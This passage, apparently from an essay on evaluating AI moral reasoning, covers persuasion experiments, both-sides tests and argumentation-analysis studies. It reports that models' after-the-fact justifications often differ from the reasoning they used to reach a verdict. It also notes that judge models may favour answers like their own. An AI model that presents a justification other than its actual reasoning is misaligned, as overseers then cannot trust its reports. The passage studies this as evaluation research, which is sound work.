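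| Study beforehand | Better reasons | A bias that study doesn't affect | A confusion that study clears up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Two hours | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Two days | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Random assignment matters because people who already know a lot about a moral question have usually chosen to study it. Someone who has read ten books about animal ethics may have started out of worry about animals. Comparing such readers with ordinary meat-eaters would mix the effect of knowledge with the effect of that worry.

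Studying could also shift people's views before the AI says anything, which would change how much further the conversation could shift them. Researchers should therefore compare people who gave the same rating just before the conversation. Study will have affected these people differently, so researchers should also report the results for everyone assigned to each group.

The experiment would be expensive. With the 20-point standard deviation from the earlier examples, detecting a rise in the asymmetry from 2 points to 7 takes about 1,500 people per arm at each of the two levels of study, or about 9,000 people in total, half of whom would have to study for two days. Comparing no study with two hours would cost less per person, but the expected difference is smaller, so it would need more people.

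A growing lead isn't conclusive either. Most of the available reading may come from one intellectual tradition, and two days of it could teach people that tradition's biases along with its arguments. Repeating the experiment with reading lists from different traditions would help show whether the lead comes from the arguments or the biases.

### What persuading both ways shows

Because researchers often can't establish what is true, Jones and Bergen propose testing whether an AI can persuade people towards either side of the same question. If it can, they conclude, its persuasive power can't depend on whether the claim is true.

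An AI's ability to persuade people of both true and false claims does not by itself show that its persuasiveness is unrelated to the truth. Suppose it convinces 40 people in 100 when it argues for a true claim and 20 in 100 when it argues for a false one. It can persuade people either way, but it succeeds twice as often with the true claim. Concluding that truth makes no difference would require about equal effects in a test that would have detected a difference. Even then, the result would cover only the audience and questions in the test.

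An AI's ability to persuade people equally well of either side also doesn't show that its own moral view is unfounded. Jones and Bergen's example is whether 2 + 2 equals 4. If an AI could talk people out of this as easily as into it, it would be very persuasive and its listeners very suggestible, but its own belief that the answer is 4 would be as well founded as before.

When researchers assign an AI a side on a moral question, its argument is not a report of what it would conclude on its own. McKenna compares such a system to an "arguer for hire", which will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, unproblematic or positively right. But a good defence lawyer can argue for either side and still have a well-supported opinion about the case. Snoswell and colleagues even recommend testing whether models can reason from different ethical frameworks when asked, an ability they call *steerability*.

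If an AI argues both sides equally persuasively, finding its argument convincing is a poor reason to accept its view. Philosophers call this an *undercutting defeater* because it removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if highly persuasive AI arguments become common, they will undercut beliefs that people form through argument in general.

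McKenna is less worried about individual listeners. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lower taxes and they become less confident that taxes should rise, they have responded to reasons, which doesn't seem irrational. The two positions are compatible if the listener can check the argument. A listener who follows each step and finds no mistake has some support for the conclusion that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. They lack that support if they were persuaded without checking.

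### Assessing moral reasoning directly

If persuasion is such indirect evidence, researchers could examine the AI's reasoning instead, but good moral prose doesn't guarantee good moral reasoning. A model may give the right answer with a sensible explanation because it has seen similar texts, without understanding the reasons. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the *facsimile problem* in a plan for evaluating the moral competence of language models. They recommend adversarial tests that try to expose imitation, alongside tests that look for evidence of real competence.

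*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another problem that Haas and colleagues raise. A model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. A both-sides test deliberately uses this ability, so it can't show whether the model has a stable view. Researchers have to test for that separately by checking the model's default view.

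In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) developed an adversarial test that doesn't need a list of right answers. They gave nine models 200 high-ambiguity dilemmas from MoralChoice and let each model reach its own verdict. A judge model then identified the type of argument behind the verdict, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. The model answered, and two judges scored whether its claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient for its conclusion.

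The models defended themselves well. Most of their failures came from insufficient reasons, and these failures were associated more with hedging than with length. Every model whose reasoning the researchers could score defended the reasoning it produced before its verdict better than the justification it gave afterwards. Each of these models also used different types of argument before and after its verdict in at least 20% of dilemmas. The argument a model presents may therefore differ from the one it used to decide, and a case it is assigned to write could differ even more.

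This test scores how well a model defends a verdict, not whether the verdict is right, so it can't replace a both-sides test. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both get full marks for opposite answers. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested, so they may have favoured answers that resembled their own. They agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a defence had failed, but judges with the same bias would also agree.

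Human judges can reintroduce the audience's biases. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues asked 590 people to compare answers to 12 moral scenarios on five aspects of reasoning, including how well each answer identified and weighed the relevant facts. All six models did at least as well as a selected human answer on every aspect. In a second experiment, with new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Standard scenarios and most both-sides tests pick out the relevant facts for the AI, so they don't test whether it can find them itself.

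Most existing studies offer less than either of these. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 75% compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, 48% asked for a justification, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reference answers make little sense where reasonable people disagree, and that researchers should assess reasonableness and consistency instead.

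Direct assessment and persuasion are most useful together. Researchers could apply the critical questions to the AI's assigned case for each side and compare the scores. Suppose the case for "wrong" persuades more, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and also scores better on the questions, with a ratio of 2. If the two results are independent, the combined ratio is 3.2, which would raise a 50% estimate that the answer is "wrong" to about 76%. If the judges share the audience's bias, the second result adds much less.

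The two measures may also disagree. If "permissible" persuades more people but "wrong" holds up better under questioning, the case for "wrong" may be sound but hard to accept, or the critical questions may not have covered something that ordinary listeners noticed. Having people read the questions and answers and then rate the claim again would help show which explanation is right. If the case is sound but unintuitive, ratings should move toward "wrong" once people have seen that it can answer the objections.
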